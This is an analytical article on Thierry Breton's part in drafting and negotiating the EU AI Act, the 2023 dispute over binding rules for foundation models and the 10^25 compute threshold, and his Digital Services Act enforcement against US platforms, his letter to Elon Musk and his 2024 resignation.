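# Thierry Breton and the EU AI Act: making the law and opposing its delay

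## Breton's part in making the AI Act

Thierry Breton (born 1955) is a French business executive and politician who was the European Union's Commissioner for the Internal Market from December 2019 until he resigned in September 2024. He trained as an engineer and founded a software company before managing large technology firms. The European Commission's *Thierry Breton*, his archived official profile, lists posts at the computer maker Bull, Thomson Multimedia and France Telecom, followed by France's finance ministry, which he headed from 2005 to 2007, and eleven years leading the IT services group Atos. In Brussels he oversaw three departments, including DG Connect, which handles digital policy. Its officials prepared the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024.

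Hendrix (2024) observed in *Thierry Breton Resigns* that Breton's name and face became closely associated with the AI Act. How much of the law was his depends on how the EU legislates and on what counts as making a law.

### How the EU makes a law

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law of this kind. Its members, one from each of the 27 countries, decide on proposals together, so a commissioner cannot put forward a bill that most colleagues oppose. The bill then goes to the directly elected European Parliament and to the Council, where the national governments sit, and either can rewrite it. Parliament appoints one or two of its members (MEPs) as rapporteurs to lead its work on the bill, and the government that holds the Council's rotating six-month presidency negotiates for the Council. Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, they agree on a single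 text in closed talks with the Commission, known as a trilogue, and then vote on it.

Breton told French deputies in April 2024 that the European Parliament is like the US House of Representatives and that the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, is like the Senate. He insisted that the Commission only proposes laws, according to the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Thierry Breton* (2024).

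The AI Act took about three years from proposal to adoption. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, the governments agreed their position in December 2022 and Parliament voted on its position in June 2023. Breton (2023) gave these dates in *Artificial intelligence* that month. The trilogue ended on 8 December 2023, and formal adoption followed in the spring of 2024.

### The Act and its original timetable

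The 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI according to their risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page still presents four levels. The law bans uses at the top level, such as social scoring, which rates people by their supposed trustworthiness. Companies may sell high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, only if the systems meet set requirements. At the next level, companies only have to be open about their use of AI, for example by telling people who use a chatbot that they are talking to a machine. The Commission left all other uses alone, including spam filters.

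Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission official who led the drafting, told Samila in *Artificial intelligence in Europe* that the high-risk level contains most of the law's provisions and places the greatest burden on companies. A provider has to document the system, control the quality of its data, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment before sale. In his June 2023 statement, Breton compared this process to the approval of a new car model before it goes on the road, and gave software that interprets X-rays as an example.

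The proposal had no rules for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released only in November 2022. Parliament and the Council later added light duties for all general-purpose AI models and heavier ones for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. They then spread the Act's start dates over three years.

| Date in the 2024 text | What begins to apply |
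|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, including the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers |

The EU has since changed part of this timetable. The costliest stage came late, which matters for the later argument. When Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* appeared in September 2025, the bans already applied, but the main high-risk provisions were not due to apply for another eleven months.

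### Sponsor, author or negotiator

People usually praise someone in Breton's position as an "architect", though Samila calls Mazzini, a civil servant, the chief architect. The word can describe at least three different jobs.

Ursula von der Leyen has a better claim than Breton to being the politician who wanted the law. In May 2018 Roberto Viola, the head of DG Connect, told MEPs that his department planned no AI legislation before the Commission's term ended in autumn 2019, according to Agence Europe's *Roberto Viola defends Commission's strategy on artificial intelligence to MEPs*. The change came in July 2019, when von der Leyen (2019), then a candidate for Commission president, promised in *A Union that strives for more* to put forward legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within 100 days of taking office. Breton was not yet involved. France first nominated Sylvie Goulard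 as its commissioner, and he got the job only because MEPs rejected her.

Breton's first statements on regulating AI were mixed. In his written answers to Parliament, *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-Designate*, Breton (2019) undertook to "lead the work" on a regulatory framework for AI. But at his hearing on 14 November 2019, he told MEPs "I won't be the voice of regulation on AI" and described himself as the commissioner of data, according to a summary by the communications firm Edelman, *Thierry Breton, Commissioner-Designate for the Internal Market says*. Agence Europe's *After a successful hearing, Thierry Breton receives strong support from European Parliament* reports that he also expected the 100 days to produce mainly ethical guidelines and said he would not push to settle the issue too quickly. His forecast was closer to what happened than von der Leyen's promise. The Commission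 issued a white paper for consultation in February 2020 and the bill fourteen months later. Von der Leyen (2023) still claimed the result when the trilogue succeeded, calling it a commitment from her guidelines and adding "we delivered" in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the political agreement*.

Breton also shared the file with Margrethe Vestager, the Danish executive vice-president who ran competition policy. Von der Leyen had given Vestager the task of developing a European approach to AI, as the German think tank cep noted in 2019. According to *New Commission*, a briefing from the same period by the law firm Bird & Bird, Vestager would coordinate the work on AI rules, while Breton would have day-to-day responsibility for specific digital files. Vestager formally outranked Breton, but Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who covered the Act closely, told Hendrix that Breton had "completely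 sidelined" her on digital policy. This is one reporter's judgement from the week of Breton's resignation, but it fits Breton's announcement in June 2023 that he would travel to San Francisco to discuss early compliance with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

Breton has hardly any claim to have written the text. Gabriele Mazzini had worked on the Commission's AI policy since 2018, before Breton arrived. The OECD's conference biography, *Gabriele Mazzini*, credits him with designing the proposal, leading its drafting and serving as the principal adviser in the negotiations. The European Angel Summit's biography, also titled *Gabriele Mazzini*, says "co-drafted". Speakers usually supply these biographies themselves, and "co-drafted" is probably more accurate because a whole department worked on the bill.

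Breton could also get the details wrong. In the Assemblée nationale record, he lists AI for recruitment and in health among the uses that the Act bans, but the Act treats recruitment tools and many medical ones as high-risk and allows them under conditions. A note-taker may have compressed what he said, and he had described the medical case correctly a year earlier. Ministers seldom draft their own bills, but the distinction between sponsor and draftsman matters here because Breton and Mazzini later disagreed about the law. By September 2025, Mazzini wanted to stop the law or change it substantially, and had doubts about regulating AI technology at all, according to an interview that Silicon Continent quotes. Citing "the architect of the AI Act" for or against the law is therefore ambiguous unless the man is named.

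Three people had a mandate to trade concessions in the negotiations. Parliament's two rapporteurs were the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache. Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and artificial intelligence, negotiated for the Council because Spain held its presidency in the second half of 2023. Breton could propose compromises and put pressure on people, but he had no vote. In an interview with Serhan for TIME magazine in September 2024, he called himself an "honest broker" between the parties.

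This describes his formal position accurately but somewhat understates his interests. The Commission was defending its own bill and stood to gain powers from the deal. That night, in *The European AI Act is here!*, Breton (2023) announced that the new AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, would sit "in my services". He did not name the rapporteurs or Artigas in the statement.

The best measure of what Parliament and the Council contributed is how much the law differs from the proposal. Mazzini (2025) lists the additions: more bans, more high-risk uses, more duties for organisations that deploy AI systems, and all the rules on models. Breton told the French deputies that Parliament had added the part on foundation models, as general-purpose models were then called, but Mazzini attributes it to both Parliament and the Council. Breton did take a side on that part, supporting binding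 rules over the self-regulation that France, Germany and Italy wanted in late 2023, so that is the place to look for his personal influence on the final text.

He has since described the division of labour in much the same way. "My mission was to propose a law", he told MEPs in February 2026, "and you created the law" (LaPresse, 2026). He was speaking at a hearing about the US decision to bar him from the country over his work as a regulator, so he had an obvious reason to share authorship of the law. But he had said the same in Paris two years earlier, when he faced no penalty.

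It seems fair to call him the responsible minister. He inherited von der Leyen's promise, relied on officials to turn it into a draft law, and then spent about three years helping to get it passed.

### His principles of regulation

In the December 2023 statement, Breton described his approach as regulating "as little as possible, as much as needed". He had made a similar point in February 2020, when he told Parliament that the aim was confidence in AI without over-regulation, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament weighs in on future White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. Vestager also expressed this idea in the press release that accompanied the 2021 proposal, the European Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021). She promises rules only "where strictly needed", while Breton talks mostly about Europe as a hub of excellence and the industrial potential of AI.

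The formula gives little guidance for actual decisions, since almost everybody in the debate could accept it while disagreeing about what is needed. But it does place the burden of proof on whoever wants a rule, and by that standard the finished Act is awkward for Breton. Mazzini counts 144 pages in the EU's Official Journal and more than 70 follow-up tasks for the Commission to carry out or oversee. He also complains that the rules on general-purpose models are vague and leave essential details to a code of practice, which providers may follow to show that they comply. Much of the growth happened in Parliament and the Council, but Breton can hardly disown it, because he praised the outcome as balanced and well calibrated.

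The formula therefore commits him to accept simplification in principle, and he should want to remove any duty shown to protect nobody. It leaves him freer to oppose a delay, because postponing a rule that people needed in 2024 does not make it unnecessary. He would still have to answer the objection that companies cannot comply before the technical standards exist.

His second idea was that whoever sets rules first shapes the global standard. He was already arguing this in 2021, when Bertuzzi and Noyan quoted him on the advantage of the EU "being the first mover". In December 2023 he also used it to explain opposition to the law, saying that companies backed by non-EU countries had tried to discourage the Commission because they knew the advantage of setting rules first. He offered no evidence for that motive. A company could make the objections he attributed to them, that the law was too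 complicated and bad for innovation, simply because compliance costs money.

The claim mixes two mechanisms. One is that Europe is a large market, and any company that wants to operate there must follow its rules, as Mazzini told Samila. That would be true even if the EU had legislated later. Only the second mechanism depends on timing, because it relies on later governments looking at the existing law before they write their own. In 2019 von der Leyen cited the precedent of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which she said many countries had followed. One successful precedent is some evidence, but not much. Mazzini also mentioned a disadvantage for European start-ups that Breton's version leaves out. They must comply with the Act in their home market from the beginning, whereas a foreign competitor can grow elsewhere and face the same rules once it has the money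 to deal with them.

This second idea makes it much harder for Breton to support a delay than the first does. Every postponement shrinks Europe's lead in rule-making and gives others a reason to wait and see. The argument also fails if others never imitate the Act, and he then has to rely on the protection that the Act gives Europeans.

Breton also promised businesses legal certainty, writing in June 2023 that a clear legal framework "always" gives start-ups the certainty they need to innovate. Taken seriously, that promise commits him to stable dates and clear texts, which is a problem if Mazzini is right that the Act lacks the necessary clarity. On timing, Breton said in 2023 that Europe could not afford to sit back and wait until 2026, when the law was due to apply. He had already begun work with AI developers on an "AI Pact", a voluntary arrangement to prepare for the rules before they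 became binding.

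## Binding rules or self-regulation for foundation models

In the autumn of 2023, Parliament and the governments still disagreed about what the AI Act should require of companies that develop foundation models, on which other companies build their own products. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Spanish presidency explained to the national ambassadors that Parliament and the Council had each tried to fill the gap in the 2021 bill, but at different points in the supply chain. The Council wanted rules for general-purpose AI systems that might end up in a high-risk use, and would have let the Commission adjust the requirements later. Parliament wanted developers to meet requirements for the models themselves before anybody built a product on them.

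### Three proposals

Parliament's position of June 2023 put binding duties on the developers of all foundation models. That autumn, the Spanish presidency proposed a tiered approach as a compromise. Every developer would have light duties, and only the developers of the most powerful models would have to look for large-scale risks and reduce them. France, Germany and Italy wanted neither version in the law. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would have to follow a code but would at first face no sanctions for breaking it.

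### From the tiers to the deal

The tiered approach looked settled until 10 November, when Parliament's team walked out of a technical meeting after the largest member states asked to withdraw the planned rules on foundation models. Five days later Benifei, Parliament's co-rapporteur, said one way out of the deadlock, which he disliked, was to remove the models from the text and leave them to later implementing acts. France, Germany and Italy circulated their joint paper on 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

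The Commission circulated its own compromise the next day. It kept the tiers but applied them to "general-purpose AI models" instead of "foundation models", and gave codes of practice a central role.

This did not end the deadlock, and the negotiators parted without progress on 27 November, as Agence Europe's *AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports. The MEPs would accept a code if basic legal duties accompanied it, and wanted binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. The presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes. But the draft it sent to the ambassadors the next day contained binding duties in two tiers, although it called them "very limited". The final trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December and ended with a deal that kept both tiers.

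### The three governments' case

The governments' main premise was that the risks of AI come from its applications and not from the technology itself, according to a Reuters report on their joint paper, carried by Inquirer Technology as *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, a Paris company founded that April to develop foundation models, made a version of this argument in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2023). Mensch compared a foundation model to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, he argued, but governments ban the malware and not the language. He regarded language models as a more abstract way of programming a computer and saw nothing in their behaviour that called for different treatment.

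The comparison works for many uses, such as helping a weather service study clouds or suggesting cat videos, neither of which seems to need a regulator. It works much less well for a company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model. The Act makes that company responsible for the tool's documentation and performance. If its programmers wrote the tool in C, they could inspect the rules it uses to rank candidates. With a foundation model, they inherit behaviour from training data they have never seen, and they do not know what the developer tested. So even if every risk arises in use, the company needs information that only the developer has. The MEPs made this argument on 27 November, when they asked for developers to be required to give companies building on their models the technical information they needed to comply.

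The three governments had already conceded much of this. Their plan required developers to write model cards, summaries of how a model works, what it can do and what its limits are. So they agreed that other companies should get this information. The dispute was about whether anybody could force a developer to provide it.

Rules on uses would also miss some risks. In the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December, the negotiators listed help with developing weapons, offensive hacking and models that make copies of themselves. Criminals do not submit their tools for conformity assessment, so only the developer can check beforehand how much help a model gives. This argument was fairly speculative in 2023, but Mensch has since supplied some evidence for it. In May 2026 he told French deputies that Mistral's models could find all the software vulnerabilities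 publicly credited to Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch* (2026). He meant this as a reason for Europe to have its own models. But a programming language cannot search other people's software for weaknesses, which is the kind of difference in behaviour he had said did not exist.

The governments also argued that "un-tested norms" would hold back European companies. A vague duty does cost a start-up proportionally more than it costs Google, and the governments were right that the field was unsettled. In 2023 there was no agreed way to measure whether a model was dangerous, and Franziska Brantner, a state secretary at Germany's economy ministry, told Reuters that the technical and legal terrain was still undefined.

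But the effect on European business depends on which companies one counts. Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha developed models, while many more European companies only wanted to use them. Without duties for developers, the companies using models would have had to meet the Act's requirements alone, often for products built on American models. Large American companies did not obviously stand to lose from a softer regime either. Six industry associations, including BSA and CCIA, whose members include large US technology companies, wrote to the negotiators on 27 November to ask for room for co-regulation. In *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle*, published in Le Monde, Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) and eleven other AI specialists argued that giving up an ambitious legal framework would weaken Europe's historic position.

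Mensch's 2026 testimony also gives some idea of the cost of compliance. He said that five of Mistral's roughly 1,000 employees worked on it, and that this was tiresome but manageable for a company of its size. Those five also deal with privacy and copyright law, so the AI Act accounts for only part of the expense. He was more worried about new founders, who he said would be scared off and leave for the United States. That may be true, but he gave no figures, and Mistral's experience cannot settle the question because the company already existed when the Act passed.

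The governments' last premise was that the EU could wait to set up penalties until companies had broken the code over a period of time. There is a decent argument for waiting, since it is arbitrary to fine a company for missing a target that nobody has defined. But without penalties, a developer could have saved money by skipping thorough testing and lost nothing. Adding penalties later might also have required another EU law, and the AI Act took three years.

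On balance, the governments had good reason to start with light, adaptable duties but little reason to make them unenforceable, particularly the duty to inform other companies.

### Mistral's lobbying and Breton's reply

Breton answered the campaign in late November, at an event that the newspaper La Tribune held in Marseille, mainly by asking who was behind it. He said that it was normal for Mistral to lobby but that the Commission was not fooled: "It is defending its business today, and not the general interest." He said much the same of OpenAI, and asked everyone lobbying in France whose interests they were speaking for. Cyrielle Chatelain, the rapporteur of a French parliamentary inquiry, read out these remarks from La Tribune when Breton testified under oath in April 2026, and they appear in the Assemblée nationale record of the hearing. In Marseille he also contrasted Mistral with Kyutai,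 a new non-profit AI laboratory in Paris that he praised for serving the public, according to HyScaler's *Empower Ambitions* (2023).

Mistral had good access to the French government. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, was France's digital minister until May 2022 and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against business influence in Brussels, claims that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". PYMNTS reported that Jean-Noël Barrot, then the French digital minister, denied that France had become a spokesman for private interests and said that the government had listened to everyone. Mistral's access does not prove that it influenced the government, and France and Germany had their own reasons to want a European competitor to OpenAI. The final law also has binding rules for models, so it is hard to say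 that the lobbying decided the result.

Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules, as Bertuzzi (2024) later reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. This makes Breton's suspicion look more reasonable and weakens the claim that lighter rules would simply protect a European champion from the Americans. But Mistral would have wanted lighter rules with or without Microsoft, so the talks do not show that it was lobbying on Microsoft's behalf.

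Breton's reply is incomplete as an argument. His remarks about motive do not show whether Mensch's comparison with C is right, because that does not depend on what Mistral stood to earn from it.

At the 2026 hearing Breton defended the remarks on procedural grounds, saying that lobbyists should speak during the consultation and may approach members of Parliament afterwards, but should stop once the trilogue begins. But the Commission had consulted the public before ChatGPT existed, and the negotiators worked out the tiers during the trilogue, so under his rule the affected companies could not have commented on them. When Chatelain asked who had lobbied for Mistral, Breton answered that there had been several people and that he no longer remembered their names.

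### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The negotiators decided which models belong in the law's upper tier by the amount of computation used in training. Under the text of 6 December, regulators presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions.

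The threshold applies to the total number of operations used in training, regardless of how quickly they are performed. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, ten thousand chips would reach 10^25 operations in about a month and a thousand would take almost ten months, but the law treats the two resulting models the same way.

A common estimate for the total is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

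Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of words it is trained on. The 6 is there because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the total is about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. These are roughly the sizes of two Llama models that Meta released in 2024. The total also depends on the amount of training data, so the 70-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

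The presidency's draft of 28 November had set the figure at 10^26, and at that level the presumption would not have covered even the 405-billion-parameter model. The draft also had a separate test of reach, which a model met if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. The negotiators dropped this as an automatic test, though the final Act keeps the number of business users among the factors the Commission weighs when it designates a model itself.

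Cédric O still objects to the threshold. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026), he says it makes no sense to regulate a technology's power regardless of its use, and that strong duties should depend on whether the field is risky or the number of users is large. He also expects powerful models to become easier to train, so small companies will exceed the threshold. He is probably right about the trend. At two dollars per chip-hour, the chips in the example above would reach 10^25 operations for about $14 million, excluding staff, data and failed attempts. That is a lot for a new company but not for one that has raised hundreds of millions, and the price should keep falling.

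Computation is a rough proxy for danger, but its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there are no users to count and no finished model to test. To correct mistakes, the negotiators' text lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. It also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold and change the threshold as technology improves. Cédric O told the deputies that developers above the threshold must ask for authorisation, but the text only requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks.

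### What the deal contained

The duties in the final law closely follow the text of 6 December:

| Developers of all general-purpose models | Developers of models with systemic risk must also |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and give it to regulators on request | Evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave |
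| Tell companies that build on the model what it can do and where its limits lie | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Have a policy for respecting EU copyright law | Record and report serious incidents |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks |

The draft of 28 November required every developer to evaluate its model by standardised methods. Eight days later, only developers of upper-tier models had to do so, and the negotiators had added adversarial testing for them. The threshold for the upper tier was also lower, so more models would face the heavier duties, while developers of ordinary models had less to do.

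The three governments gained most from the codes of practice. Until European standards exist, developers can use a code to show that they meet their legal duties, and a company that rejects the code has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. As in the governments' plan, industry helps to write the details, but the legal duties remain if the code fails. The governments also got part of what they wanted on sanctions, because the duties began to apply in August 2025 but the Commission's power to fine model developers began only a year later.

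Developers who publish an open-source model's parameters and architecture under a free licence do not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other companies, unless the model has systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. On 28 November the presidency was asking the governments whether they could accept such an exemption, which suggests that the demand came at least partly from Parliament, although the exemption is often seen as another gain for France. It suited Mistral, which built its reputation on models that anyone could download and modify.

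Breton (2023), in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*, called the result a "binding but balanced framework" for large models. He stressed that developers would have to share important information with the companies, many of them small, that build on their models. This requirement is the best argument for the deal, and a better answer to Mistral than the one he had given in Marseille.

### How far the tiers were Breton's

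According to the Assemblée nationale record of April 2024, Breton credited Parliament with the rules on models and said the Commission's own proposal had been based only on risk. Cédric O gave almost the opposite account in 2026, testifying that the Commission "woke up" after Elon Musk's letter about the dangers of AI and decided that it urgently had to regulate large models. He dates the provisions he objects to from September 2023.

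Breton's version fits the dates better. The Council adopted its article on general-purpose systems in December 2022, before Musk and others published their letter in March 2023, and Parliament voted for rules on foundation models in June 2023. But Breton leaves out the Council's part and what happened in the trilogue. Parliament's position had no computation threshold. The Spanish presidency and the Commission introduced one in the later compromises they drafted, so Cédric O is partly right if he means the tiers and not the whole idea of regulating models.

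Breton is best described as a broker with a clear preference for binding rules. The presidency proposed the tiered approach and Parliament supplied most of the pressure for binding rules, so he did not drive the approach from the start. But he did more than accept it. The Commission put forward its own tiered text the day after the three governments asked for self-regulation, and within about a week he was publicly criticising the French company that would have benefited most from their plan. It is unclear how much of the Commission's text was his own work, as his officials would have drafted it. On the main question of whether the duties would be binding, he got the result he wanted.

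## Enforcement against US platforms and the end of his term

Breton never enforced the AI Act against a model developer, because the Act's duties for model developers began to apply almost a year after he left office. His conflict with Washington came from another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022. It sets out what online platforms must do about illegal posts, advertising, recommendation algorithms and child safety.

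### How a DSA case works

The Commission supervises platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and national regulators supervise most of the rest. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 53* (2024), Breton compared this with banking, where a European authority supervises the banks big enough to endanger the whole system. He told the deputies that 169 of his staff worked on supervising platforms.

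Every year the largest platforms have to assess how their services could contribute to "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections, and then reduce those risks. The AI Act later used the same phrase for dangers from AI models.

The Commission usually begins a case by requesting information from the company. If the answers leave doubts, it can open formal proceedings, which allow it to order interim measures or accept binding commitments. Otherwise it sends preliminary findings, a provisional account of what the company did wrong, and the company can read the file and reply. Only then can the Commission decide that the company broke the law and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

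People often confuse a request for information with formal proceedings. *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), a staff report of the US House Judiciary Committee, dates an investigation of X to October 2023, but the press release it cites announced only a request for information. Formal proceedings followed in December.

As a last resort, the Commission can ask for a platform to be suspended if it keeps breaking the law and causes serious harm through a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. The national regulator must then go to court, in Ireland for X, Meta and TikTok, and the court can restrict access for four weeks at a time. The House Judiciary Committee omits the court's role when it describes regulators as able to shut platforms down. Breton also makes suspension sound simpler than it is. In April 2026 he told a French parliamentary inquiry that he had fought for this power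 against "Atlanticist" colleagues and that a closure should last until the platform had dealt with its harmful effects, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 26* (2026).

### The cases he opened

Breton's department opened proceedings against all three companies within five months:

| Opened | Company and main subjects | Result by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | X: illegal content, disinformation, paid "blue ticks", advertising archive, researchers' access to data | €120 million fine over the last three subjects; the rest still open |
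| February 2024 | TikTok: protection of minors, addictive design, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | Binding commitments on the archive; preliminary findings on data access |
| April 2024 | TikTok Lite: an app that rewarded users for watching videos | TikTok withdrew the rewards in the EU |
| April 2024 | Meta: deceptive advertising, disinformation, reporting of illegal content, researchers' access to data | Preliminary findings on reporting and data access |

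The Commission opened a second case against Meta, on the protection of minors, in May 2024.

Breton announced the April case against Meta at his hearing in Paris on the day it opened. He said there were clear doubts about whether actors outside Europe were using Meta's platforms to spread disinformation before elections. He added that TikTok faced a similar case, although the February proceedings against TikTok were mainly about children, design and transparency. The Commission did not open a case about TikTok and elections until December 2024, after Breton had left.

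The €120 million fine on X in December 2025 was the first under the DSA. Breton called it derisory for companies worth hundreds or thousands of billions. But the law caps fines at 6% of annual turnover, not market value. At a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €120 million, and outside estimates put X's turnover only somewhat higher than that. If X's own turnover is the right measure, the fine was probably not far below the limit. It was far less than the figure of more than $1 billion that the House Judiciary Committee had cited from press reports five months earlier.

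He has a better point about speed. The X case took almost two years to produce a decision on blue ticks and transparency, which were probably its easiest parts. Breton told the 2026 inquiry that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, sets a period of about a year (he was speaking from memory), while the DSA sets no limit, which company lawyers exploit. He said legislators should add time limits if they wanted to amend the DSA. A deadline might push officials to bring weaker cases that courts then overturn, but the procedure can be quick when a company gives way, as in the TikTok Lite case, which took less than four months.

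He also denied that the law targets Americans, mentioning TikTok and the Chinese marketplace AliExpress. The law's text does not single out Americans, but most of the largest platforms are American, so even neutral enforcement falls mainly on US companies.

### The letter to Elon Musk

On 12 August 2024, hours before Musk was due to interview Donald Trump live on X, Breton posted an open letter to Musk. The letter cited the recent riots in Britain and the planned broadcast. Breton asked Musk to limit the amplification of harmful content around such events, to act on reports of illegal posts, and to tell Breton's team what X had done. He stressed that the DSA applied to everything on X "accessible to EU users", including Musk's own posts, and warned that officials would "make full use of our toolbox", as the correspondence published by the House Judiciary Committee shows.

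Musk could ignore Breton's letter without penalty because it was neither a formal request for information nor a decision, but he had good reason to read it as a threat. The Commission already had a case open against X, and Breton wrote that harmful effects in the EU might count in that case. Breton could not fine X on his own, but his department would prepare the decision.

The Commission disowned Breton's letter the next day. The letter's timing and wording were "neither co-ordinated or agreed" with von der Leyen or the other commissioners, according to a statement to the Financial Times that Muffett quotes in *Brussels slaps down Thierry Breton over 'harmful content' letter*. An unnamed EU official added that Breton "has his own mind and way of working and thinking".

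The most damaging criticism came from organisations that support enforcing the DSA. The free-speech group ARTICLE 19 and two digital rights organisations, Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, accepted in *Commissioner Breton needs to stop politicising the Digital Services Act* (2024) that X had to assess and reduce systemic risks. But they objected that Breton had not explained how riots in Britain, outside the EU, created such a risk inside it, or why an interview with a presidential candidate called for special measures. They argued that a newsworthy interview is not in itself a systemic risk and that people have a right to hear it. They also asked how a platform could act on speech before it happened without monitoring everyone or restricting too much.

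That last objection is hard to answer. In an earlier letter to Musk, on 10 October 2023, Breton (2023) wrote that he had "indications" that people were using X to spread illegal content in the EU after the Hamas attacks on Israel. That letter concerned material allegedly already on the platform, whereas in August 2024 he wrote before the event had taken place, knowing only who would take part and when it would start.

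Other critics, including The Future of Free Speech and TechFreedom, went further and accused him of "an alarming disregard for freedom of expression", Tar reported. A more sympathetic article in Prospect presented the letter as a reminder of X's duties, but conceded that it had problems.

Breton defended himself on 21 August in a reply to Jim Jordan, the Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee. He wrote that the DSA "does not regulate content" and that the Commission would never interfere in American democracy. He said he wanted to be sure X's safety systems could cope with a likely surge in activity, which might spread illegal content or disinformation in the EU.

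A regulator can legitimately worry about a surge, but that concern would apply equally to any huge live event. Jordan replied that, as far as he knew, Breton had sent no similar letter about other American political broadcasts on X. Breton does not seem to have answered this in his surviving correspondence. Jordan's point that the DSA mentions "content" more than a hundred times was less convincing, since a law can mention content often without determining what people may say.

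Breton's claim about content is still too simple. The DSA does not make new kinds of speech illegal, but the duty to reduce systemic risks also covers disinformation, much of which is lawful. The committee concludes that platforms must therefore remove whatever European officials dislike. The three organisations say that the law requires or encourages removal only of illegal content. A platform can also reduce a risk by labelling posts or changing what its algorithm recommends. This leaves officials considerable room for judgement, which is a reason to be careful about which speech they mention in public.

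The critics were right about the letter, but it is weaker evidence that the DSA itself is a censorship law, because the Commission never penalised X for the interview. The Commission fined X in 2025 for misleading users with blue ticks and for transparency failures, objections it had already set out in July 2024, a month before Breton's letter.

### The resignation

Breton resigned on 16 September 2024, five weeks after the letter. France had nominated him for a second term, but in his resignation letter he accused von der Leyen of asking France to withdraw his name, for personal reasons she had never discussed with him, and offering it a more influential post in return. He called this "questionable governance" and left with immediate effect.

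Von der Leyen's spokespeople said she had accepted his resignation but would not discuss her talks with governments. France nominated Stéphane Séjourné the same day, and von der Leyen made him an executive vice-president, a higher rank than Breton had held. The appointment fits Breton's account of a trade but does not explain why she wanted him gone.

The House Judiciary Committee writes that he resigned under pressure from von der Leyen "following the Committee's engagement" with him. Jordan did send his second letter on 10 September, before the resignation, but the committee offers no evidence that his letters influenced her. She and Breton already had a poor relationship. In March 2024 he had publicly pointed out how little support she received from her own party's delegates. The Musk letter may have made it easier to remove him, since her staff had just had to disown it. There is no public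 evidence that she removed him because of how he enforced the DSA, and in the Assemblée nationale record he attributes his departure to a lack of governance.

### Tariffs and the visa ban

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the argument over the DSA became part of a trade dispute. In a Guardian article that year, Breton urged the EU to resist US pressure over its technology rules and tariffs. He told the 2026 inquiry that the highest American authorities had explicitly weighed the survival of these laws against higher tariffs. In August 2025 Trump did threaten new tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to US companies.

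Breton's position was close to official policy. His successor, Henna Virkkunen, said in July 2025 that EU rules on content moderation, digital competition and AI were not up for negotiation, according to a press report quoted by the House Judiciary Committee. A sensible argument for refusing to negotiate is that a government that gets a law changed by threatening tariffs has good reason to try again. But tariffs also hurt exporters who have nothing to do with social media, and somebody has to weigh their lost business against the value of each rule. Breton does not address that cost in his testimony.

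Breton argued that Europe had more leverage than it used because, he said, some platforms earn 30%, 40% or even 50% of their profits there. At another point he gave the same percentages for turnover, which is too high for Meta at least, since Europe brought in a little under a quarter of its revenue in 2024. While discussing suspension, he also said the EU should use its weight in the new "power struggle" with these companies. This undermines his defence of the DSA as ordinary law enforcement, because a court should suspend a platform for what it did, regardless of how trade talks are going.

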